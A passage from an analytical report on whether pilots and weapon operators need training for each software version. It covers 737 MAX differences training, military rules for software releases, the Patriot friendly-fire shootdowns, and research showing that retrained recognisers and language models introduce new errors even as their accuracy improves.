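This is a clear improvement on an evaluation with no record of who the pilots were. But the least experienced pilot had about seven times as many hours as the first officer of Ethiopian 302, and six airline pilots from three wealthy countries can't represent everyone who will fly the aircraft. The manufacturer also still has some influence over the selection, because it nominates the airline pilots and the FSB decides whether to accept them. The evaluation could easily include a pilot newly qualified on the 737, whose performance might be more informative than that of another captain with 15,000 hours.

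### The 737-7 and a five-year-old test

The FAA certified the 737-7, the smallest MAX, on 3 August 2026. The FSB had compared it with the 737-8 in May 2021, using T1, the test for aircraft that should need no more than Level B training. The FAA states in a 2026 draft of its report that no information is available about the experience of the pilots in that test.

Before approving the 737-7, the FAA (2026) required updates to its flight-control software and crew alerting system, and a redesigned engine anti-ice system. The FSB's published history lists no test of the 737-7 after 2021 and does not show whether the aircraft tested that year already had the updates. The certificate came more than five years after that test. The FAA may have decided that the changes did not affect training, or that other evaluations covered them, but an airline cannot tell from the history.

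### The 737-10 as a test of the new rules

The 737-10, the largest MAX, received its certificate on 20 October 2026. According to *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10* (Ryan, 2026), it was the first commercial aircraft to go through the full requirements of the 2020 Act. Boeing had 1,555 orders for it, more than 30% of outstanding MAX orders, so many pilots will eventually fly it.

Its most relevant new feature is the enhanced angle-of-attack system. The Federal Register (2025) describes it as "synthetic", which usually means that software estimates the angle from other measurements and does not rely only on the vanes. Crews will also be able to silence false stall and overspeed warnings.

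The new system should make a sensor failure easier to handle. Bill Quashnock, Boeing's deputy chief pilot for the 737, said in the company's *Key 737 MAX upgrade to ease pilot workload* (2026) that crews currently have to work through an extensive checklist and that the new one is much simpler.

The FSB evaluated the system in May and June 2026 in a Boeing simulator that does not move. In the August draft, it assigned the system Level A training, which pilots can complete by reading. They must learn how the system works, what it displays, and how the checklists differ between aircraft with and without it. The FSB also assigned Level A to the 737-10's new landing gear.

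Level A seems reasonable for a pilot moving to the new system. The FAA's circular allows it for changes to emergency procedures that pilots read and carry out step by step, because the correct checklist is in front of them. Forgetting the details of a system that reduces their workload is also less dangerous than forgetting the details of one that adds to it.

Moving back to an older MAX is harder to judge. If a sensor fails there, a pilot used to the shorter checklist would have to deal with more alerts and a longer procedure, some of it from memory. The FSB did not evaluate this move. The draft refers readers to the special course, which every MAX pilot must complete anyway and which includes a false angle-of-attack reading. The course is a real safeguard, but the pilot may have practised that failure almost three years earlier. The MDR table gives a single entry, "A/A", for moves between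 MAX models in either direction.

These are draft findings, so the final report may have changed the level or added an evaluation of the move back. If it did neither, the question will matter to airlines for a long time. According to Ryan, the enhanced protections are mandatory for newly certificated 737s from October 2027 and for existing MAX aircraft by October 2029. Until then, an airline could easily assign a pilot to an aircraft with the new system in the morning and one without it in the afternoon.

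Airlines can shorten this period by installing the upgrades early. *InFO 25008* (2025), an FAA notice to airlines, advised American operators to follow Boeing's retrofit instructions at their earliest appropriate maintenance opportunity. Boeing is legally required to pay for the changes. Until an aircraft is upgraded, the airline could use a cockpit label or a briefing before each flight to tell crews which system they have.

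Pilots' groups had already disagreed about a similar problem, the safest way to finish the last two MAX models, as Broderick and Goldstein reported in *U.S. Pilots Split Over Boeing 737 MAX Crew Alerting Need*. A better alerting system could help crews during an emergency, but it could also confuse pilots who switched between nearly identical cockpits. Retrofitting the whole fleet removes this conflict only once the changeover is complete.

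The FSB again did its tests before the aircraft was finished. Boeing flew the last planned certification flight on 28 July, according to Boeing's *737-10 completes final certification flight* (2026), about a month or more after the FSB's evaluation. Shortly before certification, the FAA considered a software problem that affected automated navigation during some abandoned landings, and decided that it was not a safety concern. There is no sign that anything relevant to training changed after the FSB's tests, but the timing made such a change possible.

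### Could the same thing happen again?

A manufacturer would now find it much harder to do what Boeing did in January 2017, when its chief technical pilot asked the FAA to remove MCAS from the tables of differences. The FAA specifically asks about functions of this kind, so a company that left one out would struggle to explain the omission as a judgement about what pilots needed to know.

The events of 2016 are a harder test for the current circular. Boeing disclosed the MCAS redesign to the FAA staff who dealt with airworthiness, but the information never reached the staff who dealt with training. Under the circular, the head of the FSB coordinates with the FAA's flight test and human factors staff when preparing an evaluation, and the training evaluators will also ask certification staff for safety-critical information "if necessary". But evaluators who believe their description is up to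 date have no obvious reason to ask. It would be safer if certification staff automatically notified them whenever a manufacturer changed a function it had disclosed.

The circular also provides for a record of the aircraft's configuration during the evaluation, which the FAA could later use to check whether the aircraft that airlines received matched the one the FSB had tested. But the circular does not make a training level lapse when the manufacturer changes the software. For aircraft already in service, the FAA may start a new evaluation when someone proposes a "significant" modification, and the manufacturer is usually the first to judge what is significant.

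So the reforms still depend on the manufacturer's candour and competence, because a law that can punish people for hiding what they know can't make them report something they have misunderstood. In 2016, apparently neither the engineer in charge of the MAX nor the pilot who dealt with the FSB fully understood MCAS.

The FSB could reduce this dependence by running more of its own tests. For any function that moves the controls without a command, it could test pilots with unannounced sensor failures and repeat the test on the final software. The FAA already makes MAX pilots practise with a false angle-of-attack reading, because it knows how MCAS failed. Under the circular, the FSB and the manufacturer decide which failures to test in the next aircraft.

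## Do armed forces already train crews for particular software versions?

To some extent, they do. The US Air Force trains crews on major software changes, and a commander can require a check flight before they use the new version unsupervised. But under the service's general rule, crew members qualify for a model of aircraft, not for its software.

Training can also leave out the most important facts about the software. In 2003, US Army Patriot missile units shot down two friendly aircraft that their computers had misclassified as missiles. Testers had seen the system make this kind of error before the war, but the crews' training had not covered it.

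### What the Air Force requires

A military aircraft's mission software, called the operational flight program, runs its sensors, weapons and displays. A new release can change what the crew sees and which weapons they can use, even though the aircraft looks the same from outside.

In the U.S. Air Force designation "F-16C", F is the mission (fighter), 16 is the design and C is the series. The service's *Air Force Guidance Memorandum to AFMAN 11-202 Volume 1, Aircrew Training* (2024) requires crew members to complete difference training to qualify on another series of the same design. The lead command, which is responsible for that aircraft across the service, decides whether the differences are large enough to need a formal course. New software doesn't change the series letter, so this rule alone doesn't require training for a software release.

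Each aircraft also has its own training manual, and some of these require more than the general rule does. The table compares the general rule with requirements from two U.S. Air Force manuals, *F-16--Aircrew Training* (2019) and *MQ-9—Aircrew Training* (2023). The MQ-9 is an armed drone that a pilot and a sensor operator control from the ground.

| Change | Who decides | Training | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
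| Another series of the same aircraft | The lead command | A formal course if the differences are large | Depends on the aircraft's manual |
| Another F-16 block (a production standard with its own equipment) | The lead command, through the F-16 manual | Classes, simulator work that depends on the pilot's experience, and usually a supervised flight | No separate check listed |
| A major change to MQ-9 software | The operations group commander, who oversees several squadrons | Engineers teach the first instructors, who teach everyone else | A check flight if the commander requires one |
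| Automatic takeoff and landing on the MQ-9 | The operations group commander, who approves each unit's course | A course that includes items recommended by a test squadron | The unit must certify the crew |

The MQ-9 rule for major software changes is the closest of these to version-specific qualification. Whenever possible, the engineers who made the change train a small group of instructors and examiners. The operations group commander reviews this group's training records and decides what else they need. If emergency procedures have changed, the commander can require a written exam before anyone flies unsupervised. The instructors then train the other crews, and each unit keeps a monthly list of who has completed the training.

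This gives the people who know most about the software a direct role in teaching it. But the information passes from engineers to instructors to crews, and either engineers or instructors may leave out something the next group needs. The Air Force also does not define "major". A retrained target recogniser would probably not change any emergency procedure, so a commander might see no reason for an exam even if operators had to change how much they trusted its labels.

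### Can an untrained crew operate the new version?

MQ-9 units must ensure that crew members perform only tasks for which they are current and qualified or certified, unless they are in training. The Air Force grants a qualification after an examiner's formal evaluation, while a commander can certify someone without that evaluation. If the commander requires a qualification or certification for a new software version, an untrained crew may not use that version unsupervised.

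If the commander requires neither, the bar is much weaker. The U.S. Air Force can ground people for gaps in their training only under its general aircrew training manual, the manuals for individual aircraft and certain annual training memoranda. It treats all other instructions as advisory. This stops offices from grounding crews whenever they have a safety concern, but it also means a software office could not keep untrained crews from flying just by sending out a notice. It would have to persuade the people responsible for one of those documents to add the requirement.

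MQ-9 crew members each month talk through how they would handle emergencies. Anyone who lets this training expire is grounded until they complete it. The U.S. Air Force has no equally automatic rule for someone who has missed the training on a new software release.

Automatic takeoff and landing comes closer to having one. Units must develop a course and certify crews to use the function, and the course must include whatever the test squadron recommends in its bulletin. This gives testers a formal way to tell crews what they have learned. The FAA lacked such a link between its airworthiness and training staff when Boeing redesigned MCAS. However, the certification covers a named function, and the requirement does not mention renewing the certification when engineers revise the function's software.

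### When the simulator runs older software

Crews can practise with a new release on the ground only if somebody has updated the simulator. Armed forces call a simulator "concurrent" when it matches the aircraft.

The U.S. Air Force expects some F-16 units not to have a simulator. Pilots in those units who move to another block replace the simulator session with two sessions of situational emergency training. In the MQ-9 force, this training consists of talking through a realistic scenario. Pilots can learn the right steps this way, but they don't practise them under time pressure. Discussion may therefore be a poor substitute when the procedure is hard to carry out, as it was on Ethiopian 302.

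The Navy often buys simulator updates under separate contracts. In November 2016, for example, the Naval Air Warfare Center Training Systems Division (2016), or NAWCTSD, announced that it would order the H14 software for its F/A-18 trainers from Boeing, without competition. Two later plans show how much money and time such work can take:

- NAWCTSD (2023) planned a $27 million, three-year contract to put software set 31C into trainers for the older F/A-18C and D. It expected to award the contract in October 2023.
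- For the P-8A, a maritime patrol aircraft, NAWCTSD planned a $90 million, four-year contract to update simulators for two named software releases and other changes to the aircraft. It scheduled its request for a proposal for June 2020 and the award for March 2023.

These are planning figures, and they don't measure how long crews flew a release before their simulators matched it. The P-8A contract also covered new hardware and computer security, so the software was only part of the cost. But a contractor that used the full four years would finish in 2027, almost seven years after the planned request.

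The Navy can also start early. It ordered the H14 trainer software more than two years before it ran operational tests of H14 on the aircraft in 2019. But the contractor may then have to build the trainer around software that is still changing.

A technical change could shorten the delay. The Air Force Life Cycle Management Center, which supports more than 350 training devices for combat aircraft, reports that it is using "virtualization" of operational flight programs in its work on F-16 simulators. This generally means running the aircraft's own software on ordinary computers, so that engineers don't have to write an imitation of it. The method should suit a target recogniser well, because a simulator could run the same model as the weapon. The simulator would still need realistic images, and an operator who practised only on summer scenes would learn little about how the model behaved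 in snow.

### Releases that arrive before the tests are finished

Instructors also need to know what the new software does in practice, including things its developers didn't intend. Much of this information comes from operational tests, in which military crews use the system in realistic conditions. The Pentagon's Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) oversees these tests and publishes the results.

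The Navy has released F/A-18 software without completing operational testing. According to DOT&E's *F/A-18E/F Super Hornet*, development problems with the H16 release delayed its operational test by nine months, to June 2021. The Navy then expected to release H16 to the fleet in early 2022. DOT&E's *F/A-18E/F Super Hornet and EA-18G Growler* states that the Navy stopped the test between July and September 2022 because of severe software deficiencies. The Navy fielded H16 in the following fiscal year without finishing the test plan that DOT&E had approved.

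The next release, H18, had even less operational testing. In March 2023, the Navy decided to split H18 into three parts, and in April it sent the first part to the fleet without any operational test events.

The Navy may have had good reasons to skip operational testing, since a release can fix faults in the previous one and squadrons may badly need a new function. Developers had also tested the software themselves and could have warned pilots about the known deficiencies. But without operational testing, a release's training course has to rely mainly on what the developers intended and on the faults they happened to find.

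### What a conventional release looks like

The intended changes in H14 are at least clear. DOT&E lists six main additions, including satellite communication, a radar upgrade, and support for a new anti-ship missile and a laser-guided bomb. Pilots can study each one, and instructors can plan lessons around it. DOT&E describes these updates as periodic releases that bring major new combat capabilities, so each course has plenty to teach and crews have time to learn it before the next one.

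Such a list can include even a subtle change in behaviour. One large software release for the Navy's MH-60 helicopters reduced the number of unnecessary low-fuel warnings. A pilot who had learned to discount that warning had to unlearn the habit, like the drone operator whose software has been retrained. The helicopter pilot could learn of the change from a single line, because engineers had made it deliberately and knew what they had changed.

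In these military precedents, engineers generally write conventional software, release it in large steps and describe in writing what they changed. A commander can use that description to decide what training the crew needs, but a retrained recogniser may come without one.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is closer to the problem of a retrained recogniser because its errors were misclassifications. Its radar tracks objects in the air, and its software uses their speed, height and path to label them as aircraft or as particular kinds of missile. The software followed rules that people had written, unlike a machine-learning model, but in both cases the crew sees a label and has to decide whether to believe it.

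On the night of 22–23 March 2003, early in the Iraq war, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado that was returning to base, killing both crew members. The software had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The battery's crew believed they were under attack and had about a minute to decide whether to fire. On 2 April, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq and killed its pilot, after the system misclassified the aircraft as a ballistic missile.

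The British Ministry of Defence published its board of inquiry's findings on the Tornado in 2004. The board found that the rules for recognising anti-radiation missiles were very broad, because they covered weapons from around the world instead of the threat expected from Iraq. Similarly, the crew's training taught them to recognise generic threats, react quickly and trust the system, and did not concentrate on the threats in Iraq or on how to spot a false alarm.

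The board also found causes unrelated to training. The Tornado's identification transponder had probably failed, the battery was working without its full communications equipment, and the rules of engagement allowed it to fire in self-defence. A better-trained crew might have made the same decision.

In 2005, a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in the Iraq war. It concluded that the system had been largely automatic and that its operators had learned to trust the software. That approach suited a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq, Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties.

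When real missiles are this rare, even a very accurate classifier can produce a large share of false alarms. Suppose the software mistook a friendly aircraft for a missile on only one sortie in 10,000. Over 41,000 sorties, it would report about four false missiles alongside the nine real ones, so nearly a third of its missile warnings would be wrong. A crew that knew only the error rate would trust each warning too much. They would also need to know how rare real missiles were and which friendly flight paths looked most like a missile's.

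John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, studied the shootdowns for the Army and later described the work in *Patriot Wars* (2017). He found that operational tests had already revealed Patriot's problems with classification, but that software upgrades had not properly fixed them and the information had not reached operator training. He blamed both poorly controlled automation and crews' uncritical trust in it, and argued that crews needed much deeper training than routine drills could give them.

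As in the MCAS case, people relied on a system without knowing about a dangerous way it could fail, although others knew. The reasons were different. The MCAS omission involved deception, by Boeing's own admission. Patriot crews knew that their system classified targets, and Hawley's account does not depend on anyone having hidden the system's errors. An armed force could repeat the Patriot mistake with a retrained recogniser, without anyone acting dishonestly, by leaving the results in a test report and not telling crews about them.

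### Why a human decision may not be enough

One possible answer is to require a person to approve every attack. Scharre (2016) argues in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* that this makes a weapon safer because the operator can stop a failure before it does more damage. Without this check, a weapon could keep attacking the wrong targets until it ran out of ammunition, and others of the same type could fail in the same way.

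But in the Tornado case, a person made the decision, and it did not help. A human check works only if the person has some reason to doubt the machine. Scharre writes that to control an autonomous system, an operator must be able to predict how it will behave in its surroundings, including when it will fail, and correct it when it does. An operator who can't predict an error may not recognise it in time to correct it, especially with only a minute to decide.

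A prediction of this kind applies to a particular version. If a new version changes which aircraft the software confuses with missiles, a crew's experience with the old version may mislead them. This is the strongest reason to teach operators about each version's errors as well as its new functions.

### How the Army and Navy train for new releases

The Army releases Patriot software in numbered "post-deployment builds". When a battalion receives a major one, specialist teams teach its soldiers how to use the new equipment and software. The Army separately certifies Patriot crews through a graded series of gunnery exercises, in which a crew has to show that it can work together under pressure. If the exercises never include a friendly aircraft that the software mistakes for a missile, a crew can pass without knowing that the software makes this mistake.

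The Navy's Aegis system, which links a warship's radar, computers and missiles, also comes in numbered versions, or baselines. Two ships of the same class can have different baselines, so the Navy runs courses for particular ones. After a major upgrade, a ship goes through Combat Systems Ship Qualification Trials, in which its crew uses the new system against practice targets. Testing the people and the software together is an advantage over testing them separately. But the trials mainly qualify a ship and the crew aboard at the time, and sailors regularly move between ships.

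Aegis and Patriot do similar jobs, but the US Navy and Army have tended to use automation differently. Aegis crews can choose how much the system does by itself, and they write the "doctrine" that determines how it responds to different kinds of targets. Setting these instructions for each mission gives the crew a reason to think in advance about what the system will do.

Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) compared Patriot and Aegis in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). They argued that the Army's approach to Patriot had done more than the Navy's approach to Aegis to encourage automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated system. The Navy's approach puts more weight on human judgement. Their comparison suggests that training and doctrine can affect how people use similar technology.

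This is still only a comparison of two systems. Patriot batteries in 2003 operated under a large number of friendly flights and expected ballistic missile attacks, so they had more opportunities to make this mistake. An Aegis crew also made a terrible mistake in 1988, when the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. The system's data correctly showed the aircraft climbing, but members of the crew reported that it was descending towards them. Patriot crews had trusted a wrong label and the *Vincennes* crew misread or disregarded correct data, so an operator of a retrained weapon needs to know both when the system is reliable and when it is not.

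### Small drones may have the weakest rules

Large organisations support all of these systems with test squadrons, schools and simulators, but the operator of a small drone may have none of these nearby.

*Introducing NATO's New UAS Training Methodology* (Haider, 2024) describes a draft of NATO's common training standard for drone operators. The draft sorts operations into three categories, Open, Specific and Certified, and requires more training as the risk rises. The factors are the drone's weight, the airspace, whether the operator can see the drone, and whether it carries passengers, weapons or other external loads, but they do not include the software version.

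This is a sensible way to measure the danger of flying the drone, but it leaves out the danger of relying on what the drone reports. An armed drone that can release a load heavier than 1 kg belongs at least in the Specific category, so its operator needs more than basic training. A light, unarmed drone that flies low and within sight could fall into the Open category, which requires only basic knowledge of subjects such as weather, safety and flight rules. If that drone carried a target recogniser, another unit could fire artillery at whatever the recogniser labelled a tank. The drone's operator might then have the least training of anyone involved, even though the attack depended on their judging whether the label was correct.

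## What does retraining change in a weapon, and for the person who knew the old version?

Retraining can raise a target recogniser's overall score while adding mistakes that its screen does not show. In one experiment, people did worse after an update made their AI assistant more accurate, because the updated assistant made new mistakes in cases where they had learned to trust it.

### Why the behaviour changes when the screen does not

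A typical recogniser turns an image into numbers and passes them through many layers of arithmetic to produce a score for each label it can give, such as "tank" or "truck". The screen shows the label with the highest score. The model's parameters control the arithmetic. During training, a program runs the model on labelled examples, measures how far its scores are from the right answers, and adjusts all the parameters slightly to reduce the average error. It repeats this a very large number of times.

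To retrain the model, the developer adds new images and trains it again, starting either from the old parameters (fine-tuning) or from random ones. Suppose the new images show tanks in snow. The model uses the same parameters to find a white tank in a white field and to classify a tractor at dusk, so adjusting them for the tank also changes the tractor's scores. The highest-scoring label usually stays the same, but if two labels had nearly equal scores, a small change can reverse their order.

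The usual retraining process does nothing to protect the answers the old model got right. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) point out in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* that the standard measure of error depends only on the right answer and the new model's confidence in it, not on what the previous version did.

Retraining the recogniser doesn't change the screen or controls, which are separate software. The specification can stay the same too. If it requires the recogniser to label 90% of test objects correctly, the old and new versions can both pass while making different mistakes.

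This can happen even without new data. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, compared two copies of the same image classifier that differed only in their random starting parameters. Both were right on 78.3% of the test images, but they gave different answers on 10.4% of the images.

### A better score with 40 new mistakes

In the technical literature, a negative flip is a case that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. Suppose a developer tests two versions of a recogniser on 1,000 images of possible targets. The old model gets 900 right. The new one fixes 70 of the 100 errors but introduces 40 new ones.

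| | New model right | New model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model right | 860 | 40 | 900 |
| Old model wrong | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Total | 930 | 70 | 1,000 |

The score rises from 90% to 93%, but 40 of the new model's 70 mistakes are on images that the old model labelled correctly. Experience with the old model would not have taught an operator to expect those mistakes.

This can't be seen from the overall scores, because an update that fixed 35 errors and introduced only five would also score 930. *Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection* (2025) gives an example of two updates that have the same net effect on accuracy, although one introduces errors in one case out of ten and the other in three out of ten.

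Where the new errors fall also matters. If they are spread evenly, the operator's old habits will still work fairly well. But suppose that 120 of the 1,000 images show tracked vehicles, some tanks and some civilian bulldozers. The old model got 118 of these right. The operator can see the tracks on the screen, and has learned to accept the model's label for tracked vehicles and double-check everything else.

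The developer then adds images of an armoured engineering vehicle that looks rather like a bulldozer, and files them under the existing label "armoured vehicle". The new model recognises this vehicle but also gives the same label to many civilian bulldozers. If 36 of the 40 new errors are on tracked vehicles, and all 70 corrections are elsewhere, the results look like this:

| Group | Images | Old model right | New model right |
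|---|---|---|---|
| Tracked vehicles | 120 | 118 (98%) | 82 (68%) |
| Everything else | 880 | 782 (89%) | 848 (96%) |
| All | 1,000 | 900 (90%) | 930 (93%) |

If the operator catches every mistake they double-check, they miss two of the old model's mistakes. With the same habits, they miss 38 of the new model's mistakes, 19 times as many, even though the new model makes 30% fewer. They also spend their time double-checking the group in which the model is now more reliable.

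These figures are invented, and the clustering is deliberately severe. But some clustering is reasonable to expect, because a model is most likely to confuse things that look alike. In *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training*, Ricci, Biondi and colleagues (2025) trained a small classifier on some categories of photographs, then retrained it with more, and found that the new "dog" category interfered with the old "cat" category.

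They explain this using the margin, the gap between the score for the correct label and the highest score for any other label. Margins tend to shrink as a developer adds categories, so a smaller shift can cause a wrong answer.

Bansal and colleagues define two kinds of compatibility, which help separate harmless new errors from dangerous ones. An update is *globally compatible* if the new model is right in every case where the old one was right. It is *locally compatible* with a particular user if the new model is right in every such case where that user trusts the model. An update can therefore introduce many errors and still be safe for an operator who already double-checks all of the affected cases.

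They also define a compatibility score, the share of the old model's correct answers that the new model keeps. In the example it is 860/900, or about 96%. The score would be the same if all 40 errors were on objects the operator double-checks, so a commander who saw only the score could not tell a fairly safe update from a dangerous one.

### How common are newly introduced errors?

Researchers calculate the rate of these errors in two ways. Yan and colleagues divide the number of errors by the number of test cases, which gives 4% in the example. Others divide it by the number of cases the old model got right, which gives 4.4%. The two rates differ much more when the old model was often wrong.

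Yan and colleagues, who named the measure, mostly used ImageNet, a large photograph collection that is a standard test for image classifiers. In the experiment closest to routine retraining, the new model was trained on twice as many pictures of the same categories. The error rate fell from 28.6% to 23.7%, but the new model got 4% of the test images wrong that the old one had got right. It must have corrected about 8.9%, so it introduced nearly one error for every two it fixed. Starting from the old model's parameters helped only a little.

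Recent results show that the problem persists. Ricci and colleagues trained classifiers on half the categories in a collection and then retrained them on the full set, which is more like teaching a recogniser to identify new kinds of vehicle. The retrained models made more new errors and were also worse overall on the original categories.

In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) compared five pairs of successive versions of language models, which produce text. On a difficult multiple-choice exam, the newer version got wrong between 24.7% and 29.3% of the questions that the older one had got right, or about 7% to 12% of all the questions. The newer version scored higher overall in four of the five pairs.

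The table puts these results on the first measure. None of the updates in it used a method to prevent new errors.

| Study | What changed | Newly introduced errors, as a share of test cases |
|---|---|---|
| Yan and colleagues | Nothing except a fresh training run | 6.4% |
| Yan and colleagues | Twice as many images, trained from random parameters | 4.0% |
| Yan and colleagues | Twice as many images, trained from the old parameters | 3.3% |
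| Ricci and colleagues | Twice as many categories, ImageNet | 9.2% of images in the old categories |
| Ricci and colleagues | Twice as many categories, a smaller collection called CIFAR100 | 14.0% of images in the old categories |
| Sheng and Lu | Five language model updates, multiple-choice exam | 7–12% |

The language model figures probably exaggerate the loss of real ability. The older models got fewer than half of the exam questions right, and some of those answers must have been lucky guesses that the newer version did not repeat. On a set of school mathematics problems, where the older models usually did better than on the exam, four of the five updates lost less than 10% of the older model's correct answers.

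*MUSCLE* (2024) reports rates above 60% for some language model updates. However, some of its tests grade summary quality on a continuous scale, so they can detect small changes that have no equivalent in a vehicle label. A more useful finding for weapons is that updates with smaller performance gains introduced more new errors. A developer who retrains often may make many such updates.

No study here tested a military recogniser, so the table doesn't show what rate of new errors to expect from one. It does show that such errors are normal, even when the average score improves.

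### Could the model warn the operator?

A recogniser can display its confidence next to each label, and an operator might hope that the new errors will show low confidence. Sheng and Lu tested this using several signals, including the new model's confidence and how far its output had moved from the old model's.

The researchers scored each signal by how often it ranked a randomly chosen new error as riskier than a randomly chosen other case. A coin toss would score 0.5 and a perfect signal 1. On the multiple-choice exam, the new model's confidence scored between 0.82 and 0.85 on only the questions the old model had got right, but a user in the field doesn't know which questions those are. On all the questions, the score fell to between 0.59 and 0.63, not much better than chance.

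Other signals worked better on mathematics or programming, but none was best everywhere. How hard a case had been for the old model only partly explained the new errors. On the exam, these errors were concentrated among answers in which the old model had low confidence, but this pattern was much weaker for mathematics and programming. Similarly, Yan and colleagues found that photographs with new errors tended to have high estimated uncertainty, but so did many others.

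An update can also make a model easier to deceive. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) distinguishes a loss of accuracy from a loss of robustness, in which the new model is vulnerable to deliberate manipulation in cases where the old one was not. This matters for a weapon because the enemy will try to fool it. An operator might know that a certain kind of camouflage didn't fool the old model, but not know that it fools the new one.

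### Training a model to keep its correct answers

Developers can discourage new errors during retraining. Bansal and colleagues proposed adding a penalty to the usual measure of error:

*total loss = ordinary loss + λ × loss on cases the old model got right*

The developer chooses λ, the extra weight given to mistakes on cases the old model got right. At zero, this is ordinary training. At 2, such a mistake counts three times as much as any other. Researchers tried this on models that predicted reoffending, deaths in hospital and unpaid loans. They could avoid many new errors with little loss of accuracy, but avoiding still more lowered accuracy more and more.

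The same penalty did not work well on photographs. As a simple baseline in tests by Yan and colleagues, it cut new errors on ImageNet only from 6.4% to 5.7%, and on wildlife photographs it increased them from 7.8% to 11.1%. Yan and colleagues found it hard to set a penalty strong enough to matter without leading the model to memorise its training images.

Their own method, focal distillation, trains the new model to reproduce the old model's scores as well as the right answers. It gives extra weight to images that the old model got right, so that the new model copies fewer of its mistakes. When they retrained the same design on the same data, this cut new errors from 6.4% to 2.4%, while the overall error rate rose only from 30.3% to 30.5%. When they set the weight much too high, the new model made more new errors than it did without focal distillation and was also less accurate.

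The loss of accuracy is larger in the more realistic case, where the new model has twice as many images. Compared with the most accurate version, which came from ordinary training with random starting parameters, a model that started from the old parameters and used focal distillation would make about 16 fewer new errors per 1,000 images but about 13 more errors in total. That could suit an operator who relies on old habits, but a new operator has no habits to protect and would only get a less accurate recogniser.

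Ricci and colleagues have since reduced this drawback. During training, they add a fixed bonus to the scores of the new categories but not the old ones, so the model learns to separate the old categories more clearly. The developer removes the bonus before using the model. By itself, this made the model worse at the new categories, so the researchers also trained it to imitate two other models, the old one and a separate one that had learned all the categories in the ordinary way.

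On ImageNet, the full method cut new errors from 9.2% to 6.1% and barely changed overall accuracy. On CIFAR100, it cut them from 14% to 9.3% and slightly improved accuracy. In both cases, about two-thirds of the new errors remained. The developer has to train an extra model and find the right size for the bonus, but the weapon still runs only one model.

Another option is to combine several models. Yan and colleagues averaged the outputs of 16 models in each version, which reduced new errors to 1.7% and improved accuracy. But this takes about 16 times as much computing power, which a small drone is unlikely to have.

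*Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) describes two further approaches. A developer can train the model to keep new errors below a set rate, or keep the old model in service and choose between the two models' answers case by case. Sheng and Lu tried a version of the second approach, giving the old model the 10% of cases that seemed riskiest. With the best signals for choosing those cases, this repaired between 29% and 40% of the new errors in their three examples. But sending a case back to the old model can also bring back an error that retraining had fixed. When they chose cases by how much the two versions differed, only one of the three examples showed a clear net gain.

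A developer could also design updates so that what each user knows about the system stays valid. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) tailors updates to individual users for a better balance between compatibility and accuracy. This might suit a personal assistant, but in a military unit it could give every operator a different model. Instructors would then have no common version to teach, and operators could not easily take over from one another.

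A more basic problem is that training the new model to imitate old answers could preserve the old model's weaknesses. The old model may have been right for a bad reason, for example because all the tanks in its training images stood on brown grass. The standard penalties also treat every new error alike, although labelling a school bus as a military truck is far worse than the reverse. A weapons developer would probably want to give the heaviest penalties to errors that could lead to an unlawful or mistaken attack.

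### An experiment with a more accurate assistant

Bansal and colleagues tested how people react to an update by having workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online job marketplace, play a game. Each worker inspected 150 box-like objects with an AI assistant that recommended whether to label each one defective. The worker could accept the recommendation, earning four cents if it was right and losing 16 if it was wrong, or choose "compute", which always gave the right answer but earned nothing.

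The researchers assigned the right answers at random, so the workers couldn't learn to spot defects themselves and could only learn when to trust Marvin. For example, Marvin might be wrong about every object that was both blue and square. Since Marvin was right 80% of the time at first, a worker who always accepted its advice would break even on average.

Halfway through, the researchers raised Marvin's accuracy to 85%. One group of workers got an update that kept the same rule for when Marvin made mistakes. A second group got a compatible update, after which Marvin might fail only on *small* blue squares. The third got an incompatible update, which introduced errors on objects that Marvin had labelled correctly.

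The compatible update improved the workers' results. With the incompatible one, they did worse than they would have done with no update, even though it made Marvin more accurate. Their results later stabilised as they learned the new pattern. In their account, the researchers do not state how many workers took part or how large the loss was, so the experiment as described is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

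The payments help to explain the result. A worker who knew exactly when to trust Marvin would earn an average of 3.2 cents per object before the update and 3.4 cents after it. The extra accuracy was worth at most 0.2 cents per object, so accepting one wrong recommendation would cancel out the gain from 80 objects, and only 75 were left. With smaller penalties for mistakes, the more accurate assistant might have raised earnings despite the confusion, but a weapon is much closer to the case where the penalties are large.

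The same researchers checked whether ordinary retraining produces incompatible updates. They trained simple models on 200 examples and then on 5,000. In the worst case, a model that predicted deaths in hospital improved overall but kept only 40% of its earlier correct answers. This is an extreme test, because a model trained on only 200 examples has learned very little. Few armed forces would field a recogniser trained so little, so an update to a fielded one would probably keep far more of its correct answers.

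### Can people notice that a model has changed?

A study of face recognition suggests that operators can't rely on sensing an update for themselves, so they may not know to take extra care while they learn the new version.

Mohanty, Lim and Luther (2023), in *What Lies Beneath?*, asked 252 people to identify soldiers in photographs from the American Civil War. For each photograph, a face recognition model produced a ranked list of possible matches, and the participant compared the faces and decided whether any showed the same person. Each participant did this eight times. The researchers randomly used either a Microsoft model from 2017 or one from 2021. After every task but the first, they asked whether the model had changed since the previous task.

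Participants were right 48.9% of the time, about as often as if they had guessed. They said the model was different in 57% of the cases where it had changed and in 62% of the cases where it had not, so their feeling that it had changed was no evidence of a change.

This is striking because the old model returned an average of 378 possible matches and the new one only 20. Participants could see the number of results, but it had no significant effect on their answers. They relied mainly on how accurate each model seemed. They rated the new model as more accurate without knowing which one they were using, so they noticed some of the improvement. But nearly every task used a different photograph, so participants may have mistaken an easier or harder face for a change in the model.

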